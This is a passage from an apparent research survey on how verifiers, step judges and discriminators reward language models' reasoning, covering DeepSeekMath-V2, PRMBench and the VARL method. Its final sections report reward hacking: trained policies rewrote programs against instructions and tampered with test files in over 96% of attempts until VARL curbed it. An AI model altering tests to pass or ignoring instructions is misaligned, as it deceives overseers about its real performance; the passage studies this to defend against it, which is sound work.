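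With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, adding the process test raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 43.2% to 47.1%. However, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. The averages suggest that the checker rejected more bad reasoning than good, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how often it rejected correct solutions that took an unusual route.

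In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check proofs without any reference. The checker listed the flaws in a proof and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, earning a higher reward the closer its score came to an expert's. It could still earn a high reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. They therefore trained a second model to judge whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score, and made its judgment part of the checker's reward.

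A complete and rigorous proof should score 1 whatever its route. The main danger is that the checker wrongly marks an unfamiliar step as a gap, and a second check of alleged flaws is a sensible protection. This second check raised the average quality of the checker's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the second model, but did not change the accuracy of the scores, so there is no direct evidence that fewer good proofs lost points. After a long search, the policy trained with this checker scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, as graded by human experts, so any bias in the checker did not stop the policy from finding valid proofs.

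The Open Proof Corpus also suggests that a good judge doesn't need the expert's proof. GPT-5 judged 89.3% of proofs correctly without a reference solution and 89.0% with one. For the seven other models tested, the reference changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Marking schemes helped the graders in Ma and colleagues' study much more, but those graders had to award partial credit on a seven-point scale, while the judges in the Open Proof Corpus only had to decide whether a proof was correct.

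Checking steps can still favor one route. The step judge in *ExpRL* (2026) extracts checkpoints from a reference solution and gives its top score to steps that directly advance that solution's path, so it can penalize other routes. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses no expert solution, but combines many attempts at a problem by keeping the steps that many of them share and dropping the rest. This removes uncommon errors, but probably also uncommon correct steps.

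### A test with alternative solutions

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested step checkers on alternative correct solutions in *PRMBench*. They took problems from PRM800K, had the reasoning model QwQ write other solutions, and removed the incorrect ones, which left 165 cases. A fair checker should accept every step. Specialized step checkers averaged 95.3 out of 100, general language models acting as checkers scored over 99, and human graders scored 96.2.

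This is weaker evidence than it looks that step checkers treat other routes fairly, because a checker that approved everything would get a perfect score. Some came close to that. Across the whole benchmark, ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but detected only 21.2% of wrong ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, accepting 82.9% of correct steps and detecting 58.2% of wrong ones.

The solutions may also not be very unusual, since QwQ could have used methods the checkers had often seen even though it did not copy the reference. A more demanding test would group correct solutions by how common their approach is and compare how often a checker rejects each group at a fixed rate of detecting errors. The result is still reassuring, because it shows that these checkers do not routinely reject a solution just for differing from the recorded one.

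### Multiplying correctness by human likeness

Damani and colleagues combine a verifier with a discriminator in a method called *VARL*. A solution that fails the verifier gets a reward of 0, and one that passes gets the discriminator's estimate D, as in RAL, so a wrong solution can never score higher than a correct one. The discriminator trains on source labels (expert or policy), but the only policy solutions in its data are ones that passed the verifier, so it learns how the policy's correct outputs differ from the expert's.

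With an ideal discriminator, D is again p_E/(p_E + π), where both probabilities now refer to the features of the output that the discriminator sees. Suppose 95% of human bug fixes are small edits and 5% are rewrites, while only 20% of the policy's correct fixes are small edits. A correct small edit then earns 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 0.83, and a correct rewrite earns 0.05/(0.05 + 0.80), or 0.06. Damani and colleagues do not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so a group of four might look like this:

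| Fix | Passes the tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | Yes | 0.83 | +0.59 |
| Rewrite | Yes | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Rewrite | Yes | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Small edit | No | 0 | −0.24 |

Training lowers the probability of the correct rewrites almost as strongly as that of the failed edit. If the group contained no successful small edit, the rewrites would score higher than the failures and become more probable. An ideal discriminator would give no reward to a kind of fix that humans never write, even if it passed every test.

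That is the intended effect in bug fixing. VARL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as human ones. Training on the tests alone also produced high accuracy, but the policy learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. Training on the discriminator's reward alone kept edits small but did not improve accuracy.

However, the method does not check the reasoning. In bug fixing, the discriminator receives the problem, the faulty program and the fixed one, but not the policy's written reasoning. The policy can therefore reason by any route, and the discriminator would not detect two mistakes that cancel out if the resulting patch looked normal.

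VARL can catch a shortcut if the shortcut is visible in the output. Damani and colleagues tested this on Countdown-Code, where a policy can pass by changing the test file instead of solving the arithmetic problem. The reward came from running the policy's solution against the policy's copy of the tests, so tampering could earn it. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied the demonstrations, 10% of which contained the same tampering. SFT followed by training on the flawed tests led to tampering in more than 96% of attempts, while VARL kept it to about 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. When tampering became common during training, the discriminator could presumably recognize it as typical of the policy, so it no longer gave the policy an advantage.

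As a side effect of penalizing tampering, the discriminator can also lower the reward for a valid expression that o4-mini seldom writes. Damani and colleagues did not compare the rewards of different valid expressions, so the size of this effect is unknown. The designer can reduce it by limiting what the discriminator is given. Damani and colleagues did this in story writing, where a discriminator given whole stories relied heavily on length, and one given short descriptions of plot, style and tone made training more stable. In Countdown-Code, a discriminator given only the test file could still detect tampering, but would have no basis for scoring one correct expression above another.
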